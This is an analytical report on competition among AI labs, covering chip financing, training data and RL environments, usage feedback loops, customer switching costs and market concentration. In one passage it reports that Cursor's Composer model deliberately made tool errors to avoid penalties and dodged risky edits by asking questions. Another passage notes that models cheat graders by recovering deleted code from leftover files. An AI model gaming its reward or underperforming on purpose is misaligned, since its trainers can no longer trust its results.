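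Suppliers have a reason to finance labs, because they profit when labs buy more compute. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft were among the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale, and Broadcom may also provide up to $42 billion of financing for infrastructure. This circular financing gives a lab money that a less important customer might not get. But if Anthropic's sales disappointed, it would buy fewer chips, so its suppliers would lose revenue while their Anthropic shares lost value. They would then be less able to support Anthropic when it needed their help.

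The Bank of England is worried about the same connections across the whole financial system. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud and technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

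The Bank found that the UK financial system had been resilient so far and that AI investment had supported global growth, and it did not predict a crash. But it noted that investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, and that government borrowing costs in several advanced economies were near two-decade highs. AI investment may be pushing interest rates up, which would make future borrowing more expensive for everyone.

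If lenders and investors pulled back, OpenAI would probably have to cut spending first, because its revenue covers only about half its costs. Anthropic could pay its current bills for longer but might struggle to meet its future commitments. Google and Meta could keep spending from their own cash, and might take over computing capacity that other labs gave up. Automation would make the cuts more damaging, because a lab whose researchers are AI systems would lose many of them if it lost half its chips.

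## Does proprietary data stay scarce?

A lab with plenty of chips and money still needs training data. AI can now generate much of it, mainly where a computer can check the answers. But AI-generated data is a poor substitute for records of how people use a product, or for companies' private data. Several products have improved after training on these two kinds of data, but many of the measured gains are small, and contracts keep labs from using much of what their customers produce.

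### Who owns the data

Publishers, authors and websites own most of the text labs use in pre-training, and licence prices are usually confidential. Labs also pay specialists to write examples of good work, such as a lawyer's answer to a legal question.

For reinforcement learning (RL), a lab needs environments, which are practice settings where a model can act. One might be a copy of Airbnb's website where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and an automatic grader checks its answer. A company with a product on sale can also record how people react to the model's work. Its customers hold private data too, such as source code and internal documents.

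| Kind of data | Who controls it | What it costs | Can AI make a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed text | Publishers, authors, websites | Negotiated privately | Partly: AI can rewrite text but can't report new events |
| Expert-written examples | The lab or a data vendor | Specialists' time | Often, if someone can check the answers |
| RL tasks | The vendor, or a lab that buys exclusive rights | Mostly $200–$2,000 per task | Often in coding and mathematics |
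| Records of use | The company that runs the product | The cost of winning and serving users | Poorly, because people are hard to simulate |
| Customers' private data | The customer | Permission, plus a training run | Hardly at all |

The task prices come from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at labs and environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter.

### Practice tasks are for sale

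More than 35 companies have started selling training environments, so a lab's rivals can buy them if they have the money. The prices are small for a frontier lab. Complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000 each, a simple copy of a website costs about the same, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million.

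A lab can pay for exclusive rights to an environment, but two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that this costs four to five times as much. The premium makes sense because the seller gives up sales to every other lab. Exclusivity gives limited protection, though, since a rival can order another environment that copies the same website.

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. If it spent half of that in the first half of 2026, environments cost less than a tenth of what it spent on R&D compute in those months. Compute is also most of the cost of training on a task. Mechanize, a company that sells tasks, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute on each one. Training on a $500 task would then cost $2,900 in total, and training on a $2,000 task would cost $4,400, so the more expensive task is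 worth buying if the model learns at least 1.5 times as much from it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts, by similar reasoning, that labs will soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize would profit if they did, but the reasoning is sound as long as models learn more from better tasks.

Tasks also become less useful for training as a model improves. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, because none of its attempts is better than the others and worth reinforcing. One researcher suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The leading lab therefore has to keep finding harder tasks, while a lab with a weaker model can still learn from the ones the leader no longer uses.

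### What AI can write for itself

AI can make many coding tasks almost for free. It can delete a feature from a working program, ask another model to restore it, and grade the result with the program's existing tests. But the second model may recover the deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this kind of cheating as their main concern about quality, and one founder said a robust grader takes "many many iterations". Solutions that pass the same tests can also differ greatly in how well they are designed.

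Tasks are therefore cheap to generate, but making sure they are good still requires checking. Companies that wanted to make more tasks were limited mainly by the work of managing contractors and controlling quality. They worried, among other things, that contractors would secretly let AI do the work. As AI gets better at finding flaws in graders, checking should cost every lab less, which would make purchased tasks an even weaker advantage.

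Much of the data for automating AI research can come from AI itself. A lab can test a new training recipe by running an experiment, which takes compute but doesn't require customers. The next model can then learn from records of these experiments how research succeeds or fails. Labs with more compute can produce more of these records and keep them private.

### What somebody has to measure

Other data comes only from outside the computer. A model can predict how a chemical will affect a cell or how buyers will respond to a new price, but somebody has to run the experiment or offer the price to find out whether the prediction was right.

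Faster algorithm research makes such measurements more important, because it increases the relative advantage of measuring quickly. Suppose a company needs ten weeks of algorithm research and ten weeks of laboratory measurements to build a chemistry model. A rival that can measure twice as fast finishes in 15 weeks instead of 20, or 25% sooner. If automation makes the algorithm research ten times faster for both, the rival finishes in 6 weeks instead of 11, or 45% sooner.

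Economists disagree about whether a shortage of good data will hold back AI as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that predict it will, and one that predicts it won't because most algorithmic progress lets AI learn more from the same data. Both views could be right for different kinds of data, since better algorithms can't replace measurements that nobody has made. Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow skills, such as optimizing AI training, from the broader ones that matter to the economy. A shortage of real-world data would probably slow the broad skills more, so a lab's automated research could improve faster than its products.

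### The usage loop

A popular product can produce its own supply of data. More users give more feedback, the company uses the feedback to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described how this works for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. When Tab shows a suggestion, the programmer accepts or rejects it. In a simplified version of Cursor's method, the model then receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

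0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor takes about two hours to release the updated model and collect new reactions.

A Tab model that Cursor trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Accepted suggestions per request therefore rise by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers mainly gained fewer interruptions.

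This method needs fresh data because the training signal is reliable only if it comes from the model Cursor is currently improving. Old records lose much of their value, so the advantage comes from having many current users. A rival with a tenth of the traffic would need about ten times as long to collect the data for each update, but the leader's advantage would soon disappear if its users left.

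### When the loop protects a leader

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model a leader and an entrant that both learn from their customers. Customers value each product at its basic quality plus whatever the firm has learned from data. In each period, all of them buy from the firm with the better offer, and only that firm learns. Either firm can sell below cost to win them over. The entrant wins if its basic quality exceeds the leader's by at least Δ:

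Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_L(N_L + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], for j = 0, 1, 2, …

- N_L and N_E are the numbers of periods in which the leader and the entrant have already served the market
- f_L and f_E are the value each firm adds to its product with that much experience, up to a maximum
- δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a firm values the next period relative to this one

Δ is a weighted average of the leader's current and future advantages from data, measured by comparing what each firm could offer if it won every period from now on.

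Suppose each period of use adds one point of value, up to a maximum of ten, and δ is 0.9. The leader has reached the maximum, and the entrant has no data. Data makes the leader's product ten points better today, but Δ is only 4.1. The entrant can afford to sell at a loss at first because it expects to catch up within ten periods. The table shows how Δ changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Extra basic quality the entrant needs (Δ) |
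|---|---|
| Leader has learned everything, entrant has no data | 4.1 |
| Synthetic data gives the entrant half of the learning | 1.3 |
| Both firms learn twice as much from each period of use | 8.3 |
| Only the entrant learns twice as much | −1.7 |
| Both firms can learn for 20 periods instead of 10 | 8.0 |

Automation can therefore weaken or strengthen the leader's advantage. It weakens the advantage if AI can generate what a newcomer would otherwise have to learn from users. If better algorithms let every firm get more out of its usage data, the leader benefits most because it is further along in learning from users. An entrant with much better private algorithms can win even if its basic product is slightly worse, so a firm with more data may still lose to a rival that is ahead in research.

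The model also assumes the entrant can pay for its early losses. If both products were free and neither firm could subsidize its customers, the entrant would need the full ten points. A large lead in data therefore protects OpenAI or Anthropic better against a small startup than against Google, which can fund years of losses. The protection is weaker still if the entrant can learn from the leader's outputs through distillation, which the model does not include.

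Some products learn about each customer separately, as an assistant does when it remembers a user's preferences. Hagiu and Wright show that Δ is the same in this case, but the leader earns less. Customers foresee that leaving will become harder, so they demand a better price before they commit.

Regulators could force a leader to share its data, but that doesn't always help customers. An entrant that expects to receive the data soon has less reason to sell at a loss now, so the leader can charge more in the meantime. Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, also conclude that learning from data usually creates less customer lock-in than ordinary network effects, such as those of a phone network.

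### What companies measured

Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding jobs, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports results from an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. Programmers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, but the paper gives no sample size or margin of error. Cursor trained on real use because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer.

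Real feedback also taught Composer to cheat. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had used a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make such mistakes deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor found and corrected both problems, but they show that a lab with a lot of feedback also needs people who can spot what is wrong with it.

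Microsoft's results for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, are weaker but better documented. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes merging three models that suggest edits into one. The engineers started from recordings of real editing sessions, which contained too few examples of programmers making several related edits. They had AI extend the recordings with plausible next edits, and another model graded the results. AI replaced much of the human labelling, but the recordings still came from programmers.

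The final version reduced dismissed suggestions by about 10%, but this was not statistically significant after the engineers corrected for testing many measures at once. The new model alone had increased dismissals by 12%, and the reduction appeared only after they also changed how the editor displayed suggestions. In a separate test with the model unchanged, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22%.

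Copilot's users were also valuable as testers. The engineers compared laboratory scores with live results for 20 versions of the model and found no statistically significant relationship after correction. A company without users would have had only the laboratory scores and might have released the wrong version.

Meta found larger gains in a different kind of product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions it released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure, though more engagement doesn't necessarily mean better conversations. Users' reactions were too noisy to serve as the main reward, so Meta relied mostly on trained annotators' judgments.

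All these companies compared new versions of their own products with old ones. The results are decent evidence that usage data can improve a product, but they don't show that a rival would need that data to do as well. None of the tests measured whether the improvements brought in new customers, whose use of the product would generate more data.

### Google's private data

The strongest evidence for the value of private data comes from Google. In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini on about a trillion tokens of Google's internal engineering data. The data included code reviews, documents, and records of how engineers fixed programs that wouldn't build. A failed build followed by a successful one shows which edits worked, so Google could extract millions of examples without paying anyone to label them.

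In September 2025, Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to the customized model or to ordinary Gemini without telling them which they had. Over seven working days, developers with the customized model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation to get what they wanted. The share of its accepted code that remained in the final submission was 17% higher.

Those effects are large, but Kini and colleagues did not test the obvious cheaper alternative of letting an ordinary model look up internal documents as it works. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer general model might close some of the gap by itself.

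The customized model helped mostly with Google's own work. It did 5% better than ordinary Gemini on a public test of software repairs and 16% worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Data like this seems more likely to give each company a better model for its own staff than to give one lab a better model for everyone.

A company with proprietary data may still depend on an AI lab to make good use of it. When the researchers continued training the finished base model on internal data, its score on data science problems fell from 45.8% to 11.9%. They recovered most of the loss, reaching 39.0%, by starting from an earlier stage of Gemini's training and mixing in some of its original data. Google could do this because it made the model, but a bank that wanted to train a model this way would usually have to ask a lab to do it.

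### Users without chips

Cursor had one of the largest collections of coding feedback, and its models became quite competitive. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. Cursor had been building on open-weight models from Moonshot. Good feedback and a free starting point apparently brought it close to the frontier in coding, though Cursor's benchmark may favor its own model.

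Cursor nevertheless said its training was "bottlenecked by compute" when it announced a partnership with SpaceX. In April 2026, SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete. PitchBook (2026) thinks SpaceX was paying for Cursor's model, its usage loop and its access to customers.

Nobody can tell how much of the $60 billion was for the data. But the deal suggests that data and compute are worth more together, since Cursor had users but too few chips, while SpaceX had enough chips to rent some to Anthropic. It also shows that a rich rival can get usage data by buying the product that generates it.

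### Terms, contracts and copyright

A company can't train on everything its users do. According to ConductAtlas's summary of an earlier version of Cursor's policy, Cursor could train on users' code, prompts and edits only if they had turned off Privacy Mode. Zed, which makes a competing editor, promises in its terms that neither it nor its AI suppliers will train on customers' data unless the customers opt in.

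Such terms can make a large user base much less useful for training. Suppose a leader has ten times its rival's usage, but 90% of it comes from businesses whose contracts bar training. If all the rival's users allow training, both companies have the same amount of usable data. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, as Anthropic does, may therefore have a smaller data advantage than their revenue suggests. The data they can use may also be less valuable, because the customers with the most complex work are often the most careful about sharing it.

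Labs that test these limits risk losing access to customer data. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing terms for their data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry from around the same time. Customers who worry about how their data is used can turn on stricter privacy settings or leave, and the usage loop then gets less data.

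Software companies can also restrict access to their products. Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI shopping tool and blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain. Other companies cooperate with labs. Benchling, which makes software used by biologists, has a partnership with Anthropic. Such partnerships could become valuable if they were exclusive, because a product's maker knows its unusual cases better than anyone who copies it from outside.

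Copyright mainly affects the cost of text. If courts require labs to license what they train on, the effect on competition depends on how copyright owners charge. A royalty of 2% of revenue would burden large and small labs about equally, but a fixed fee would favor large ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in about $68 billion a year, so a $1 billion fee would take about 1.5% of its annual revenue. The same fee would equal two years of revenue for a lab that brings in $500 million a year.

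A settlement over past copying takes money from a lab that has already built its models, and it may give newcomers no rights. It can still deter them by showing what a similar claim might cost. A newcomer could try to avoid that expense by starting from an open-weight model or synthetic text, but it might then inherit a legal dispute over the data used to train that model or the one that generated the text.

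## Do products hold customers when rival models are as good?

A lab that has lost its technical lead can still keep its customers if switching would take too much money or time, or mean too great a loss of quality. Switching is easy when customers use only a model, but it can be much harder when they use a product that stores their files and does part of their work.

### Why a model alone may earn little

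Labs let other companies' software call their models through an application programming interface (API) and charge for each token. A developer can often change labs by editing a few lines of code and testing the results. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, makes this easier by offering hundreds of models through one interface for a fee of about 5%. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code add saved conversations, team accounts and links to other software, so a customer who leaves has more to replace.

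In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Narayanan and Kapur argued that labs would make lasting profits mainly from products, because competition would push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. Suppose two labs have equally good models and each spends 50 cents to generate a million tokens. If one charges $1, the other can charge 95 cents and take every customer. The first lab then charges 90 cents, and so on until neither charges much more than 50 cents. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two firms are enough to eliminate the profit.

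Narayanan and Kapur think AI fits these conditions unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with similar models and costs. They can sell anywhere and change their prices freely, and their customers can switch easily. Owners of expensive infrastructure have often done badly in such markets. In the late 1990s, telecom companies increased their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Makers of business software, by contrast, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because their customers find it hard to leave.

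Selling more tokens would not necessarily solve the problem. At a 5% net margin, AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to earn back $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years. This calculation overstates the revenue needed, because companies subtract depreciation before arriving at net profit, and depreciation already includes much of what they spent on chips and buildings.

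Prices are still far above the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, almost seven times the $2.4 billion that Kahn estimates it spent on serving customers. Narayanan and Kapur expect such margins to shrink once chips are less scarce and models improve more slowly. They acknowledge that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects scarcity to protect the margins, and that a colleague attributes the low profits of earlier infrastructure companies to regulation.

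Their argument also assumes that no lab pulls far ahead. They consider it highly implausible that self-improving AI would give one lab such a lead. If it did, customers would have good reason to pay that lab more, and the lab would not need to lock them in.

### What makes a product hard to leave

Some customers get an AI assistant with software they already buy, without choosing an AI supplier. Google includes Gemini in Workspace, its office software, and Microsoft includes Copilot in Microsoft 365. The assistant seems free to a company that already pays for the software, while OpenAI or Anthropic has to persuade that company to pay for another product. In 2025, The Information reported that Google had raised the price of Workspace slightly when it added Gemini. Microsoft gave away some Copilot features but charged $30 a month for the version that works with Office. Such offers could lead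 businesses to cancel their chatbot subscriptions.

Stored memory and files tie a customer to a product more gradually. After a year with one team, an assistant may have access to the team's past conversations, documents, custom instructions and tests. Without these, an equally capable rival model could still give worse answers at first. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI has announced Businesses in ChatGPT, where companies can store information about themselves.

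An assistant's connections to a company's other systems take work to build and test, so replacing them is expensive. But the records the assistant needs are often stored in software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP, which can decide how much access a lab gets. Common standards for these connections would also let a customer replace one lab's assistant with another's. This lock-in may therefore help the established software companies more than the labs.

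Staff get used to a particular product and may lose practice at working without AI. Some users also become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. Reputation matters most for work such as legal advice or strategy, where the buyer can't easily tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

Before a business lets AI read its source code or customer records, its security and legal staff usually have to approve the supplier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their compliance procedures, and into the systems that test and release their code, that a better rival model would not replace it. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of 6 to 12 months and expects switching costs to last longer. That may be true of many customers, but Microsoft cancelled Claude Code subscriptions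 in 2026, though it had an unusually easy alternative because it owns GitHub Copilot.

Agents that run whole workflows could be the hardest products to replace. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which works more like a colleague than a tool. An agent like this that worked with every team could pick up knowledge nobody had written down, and Narayanan and Kapur warn that the company might then be unable to replace it. They expect companies to resist such products for that reason.

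Once customers depend on a product, a lab might charge for results instead of tokens, for example by charging a fee for each customer complaint it resolves. That would let it keep more of the value it creates, but results are hard to measure. A lab could close complaints without fixing the problem, and a customer could put several problems into one complaint.

Multi-year contracts, such as the ones Anthropic offers at a discount, can strengthen any of these ties. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long contracts so they can still change suppliers.

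### What developers did in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence on demand. It uses prices and daily usage for hundreds of models on OpenRouter, along with records of which models companies used on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, between July 2023 and June 2025. Neither source represents the whole market. OpenRouter attracts many young software companies, and nearly half of its recent usage was for programming, while Azure offered only some of the leading models. Both cover API customers, for whom lock-in should be weakest.

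The lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, halving roughly every two and a half months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds much slower declines within each price tier, where prices took 1.1 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Both results can hold if the models in each tier kept improving. Developers used much of the saving to buy better models, so the average price they paid for input stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025.

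Open-weight models come closest to the commodity market that Narayanan and Kapur describe, because any company with enough chips can host them. They cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Weighted by usage, their prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Closed models therefore kept most of the usage there despite their higher prices. Benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or customers may pay extra for privacy, support or a familiar name.

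Even companies that host the same open model do not seem to compete on price alone. When one of them cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by about 1.1%. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, even a small cut would attract nearly all of them. But if customers always responded that weakly, each host would maximize its profit by charging about ten times its costs. Open models' low prices make that markup unlikely, so customers probably respond more strongly over several months than from day to day.

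Usage on OpenRouter moved quickly to new models in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Labs also lost the lead quickly. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% around midyear. At the end of August, xAI's new Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share within a week, helped by subsidized prices and deals with coding apps, one of which offered it for free.

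These changes in market share do not mean that most customers switched labs. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's leading models were hardly affected. Grok's arrival did not visibly reduce usage of other leading models either. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as growth in the total market. They observed only total usage, so they can't rule out that some customers left and others replaced them.

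On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50% in two years. But most of these companies did over 90% of their work with a single model, so they seem to have often tried alternatives but rarely relied on them.

### What businesses pay for now

More recent evidence comes from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as a customer in any month it paid for an AI product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

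| Supplier | Businesses that paid in October 2026 | Change from September |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44.8% | +1.1 points |
| OpenAI | 40.6% | No change |
| SpaceXAI | 6.3% | +2.2 points |
| Any AI supplier | 56.8% | +1.0 point |

The index probably understates Google's and Microsoft's positions, because an assistant included in office software doesn't show up as a separate payment.

OpenAI's early lead did not keep Anthropic out. Anthropic quadrupled its share of businesses in a year and overtook OpenAI in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. But OpenAI's share hardly changed over that year, because many businesses added a second supplier. Based on the October figures, at least 64% of Anthropic's customers must also have paid OpenAI, because otherwise the two labs' combined customers would outnumber all the businesses that paid for AI.

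Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* puts the overlap at 79% and finds that each lab lost about 4% of its business customers a month. At that rate, a lab would keep 61% of its customers over a year. But Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. The two findings may be based on different definitions, and a company that moved most of its work to Anthropic could still be paying OpenAI.

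Customers who stay with Anthropic have been spending far more. According to Sacra, a company-research site, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. This is good evidence of demand, but it is poor evidence of lock-in because increased spending by some customers can hide the loss of others. For example, Anthropic could have lost customers who made up 39% of last year's revenue and still reached 900% if the rest spent about 15 times as much as before.

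Companies also saved money without changing suppliers. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Labs cut some prices, including an 80% cut to one OpenAI model, and some employers made cheaper models the default for their staff. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Yet only 3.6% of businesses in Ramp's sample paid for open or Chinese models. A lab can therefore keep a customer and still lose much of the revenue.

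Anthropic has charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI throughout 2026 and still gained customers. Its average price in September was 90 cents per million tokens, compared with 48 cents for OpenAI. Customers evidently don't treat the two labs' tokens as identical, although the gap partly depends on which models customers choose and how many tokens each model needs for a task. Kharazian found that the average price fell another 21% in the month before the November update.

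### Consumers leave more often

Individual subscribers are less loyal than businesses. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examines card payments by 174 million American consumers. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). In April 2026, about 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one major AI service, nearly always on a plan costing $30 a month or less.

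Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the company, were still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Subscribers switched more often around major model releases. Fewer now pay for several services at once, apparently because each service can now do more of what the others do.

Egan and colleagues then estimated how subscribers choose between services. They found that people are very sensitive to price and care much more about having some AI service than about which one. They also found that subscribers increasingly see the services as close substitutes, which would limit what any lab can charge unless the models come to differ more in quality.

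Card payment data leaves out people who use free versions or have an account through work. Someone who would never pay for ChatGPT may still use it every day out of habit, and the company could earn money from that through advertising. The study is therefore strong evidence that paid subscriptions are easy to leave, but weaker evidence about the value of a large free audience.

### What if AI can copy the product?

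Automation makes software cheaper to copy, because a rival's agents can study how a product works, write similar features and test them. In November 2026 Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's, according to Rike and Buchanan. A lab whose AI already writes most of its code probably needs far fewer engineers to build office software than Microsoft once did. But other companies can copy the lab's products too, so the lab is unlikely to keep customers for long through extra features alone.

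AI can also do much of the work of switching suppliers. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on an AI product and is considering an equally good one. The table shows what the switch might cost if AI made the technical work 90% cheaper.

| Cost of moving | People do the work | AI does the technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding connections to other systems | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Converting files and saved instructions | $100,000 | $10,000 |
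| Retraining staff | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Security and legal review | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $240,000 |

If the company looks three years ahead, its current supplier could charge up to $200,000 a year more than the rival, or 20% of the bill, without losing the customer. Once AI does the technical work of switching, the supplier could charge only $80,000 a year more. Most of the remaining cost of switching comes from people having to learn the new product and decide whether to trust it.

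Suppliers can make switching harder than the technology requires. They can limit what a customer may export, or refuse to let another company's agent into their systems. Rike and Buchanan report that United Airlines, eBay and others have moved to block AI agents from their services. An agent's knowledge of a business should in principle be easier to transfer than an employee's, because a new model can read the old one's records, but the customer needs the right to take those records. Narayanan and Kapur therefore want rules on portability before customers become dependent.

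A supplier with a record of safe use and enough money to accept liability may keep customers such as hospitals even if a newcomer's software is slightly better. A hospital considering an AI system needs to know how often the system has harmed patients and who pays when it makes a mistake. A newcomer can use AI to improve its code and prepare documents for a regulator, but it can't use AI to produce two years of results from real patients in a week.

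A lab with a strong model can also lose customers over how it handles their data. Mowshowitz lists a data-retention problem with Claude Fable among the possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Better code doesn't give a lab distribution either. Microsoft and Google already have contracts with many of the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic want to reach, and sales staff who work with them, so they can offer AI when those companies renew their office software.

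### A small lead or a large installed base?

Suppose lab A has a slightly better model than lab B, but B's model is built into software that most companies already use. A company using B's model would gain $50,000 a month by switching to A's. If switching costs $600,000, A has to stay ahead for a year for the company to recover that cost. If AI reduces the cost to $240,000, A has to stay ahead for just under five months.

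On OpenRouter, the leading model usually lost its place within a few months. If B will catch up within three months, the company would gain only $150,000 by switching, so it should stay with B even at the lower switching cost. An installed base therefore protects a lab well against rivals that get ahead briefly, but much less against a rival that automated research keeps ahead for years.

A company can also keep B for ordinary office work and pay A only for tasks where the better model matters. Many businesses already divide their work this way between OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence on prices and switching suggests roughly this division.

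| Customers | Who is more likely to keep them |
|---|---|
| Developers who use an API | Lab A, until a rival releases a better model |
| Engineering teams with large AI budgets | Lab A, though many would also pay a rival |
| Office workers who use an assistant occasionally | Lab B |
| Hospitals, banks and other regulated users | Whichever lab already has approval |
| Companies with simple, high-volume work such as translation | Neither, if an open model is good enough |
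| Individual subscribers | Neither for long |

*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reaches a similar result with a pricing model. In that model, customers who get little value from AI move to cheap open models, while those who get the most value stay with premium ones. A lab that sells a premium model should therefore cut prices mainly for the customers in between, who are most tempted to leave or split their work between suppliers.

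Lab A could have far fewer customers than lab B and still collect more money. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. In October, the median company in that top 1% spent $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median company overall spent $16.32. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and they are well placed to notice when another model writes better code. Lab A's revenue would therefore be larger but less secure, especially if it depended on a few buyers as much as Anthropic, whose five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

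Lab B's position would improve if AI spending spread to more ordinary work. Customer support departments accounted for 13.3% of the spending in October, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects them to rely on cheaper and faster models. A company that wants an assistant to answer routine questions will probably care more about price and a connection to its customer records than about a small lead in capability.

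## How concentrated would the market become?

Compute, capital and established products all favor large companies, while copying lets smaller ones stay close behind. Economists often measure market concentration with an index, but its value depends on what they count. Frontier AI is one of the least concentrated parts of the AI industry by number of models, but it is probably already highly concentrated by revenue.

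### How the index works

The concentration index, or Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would have the same score. US authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal companies.

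Amazon has about 28% of the world cloud computing market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14% (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The squares of these shares add up to 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421. If hundreds of tiny companies share the other 37%, they add almost nothing to the index, but if two companies have 14% each and a third has 9%, the index rises to 1,894. An index based only on the largest companies is therefore a minimum.

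Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated such minimum values for each step of the AI supply chain as of July 2026.

| Step | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model developers, by number of models in 2025 | – | About 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter | 19% | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7 |
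| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

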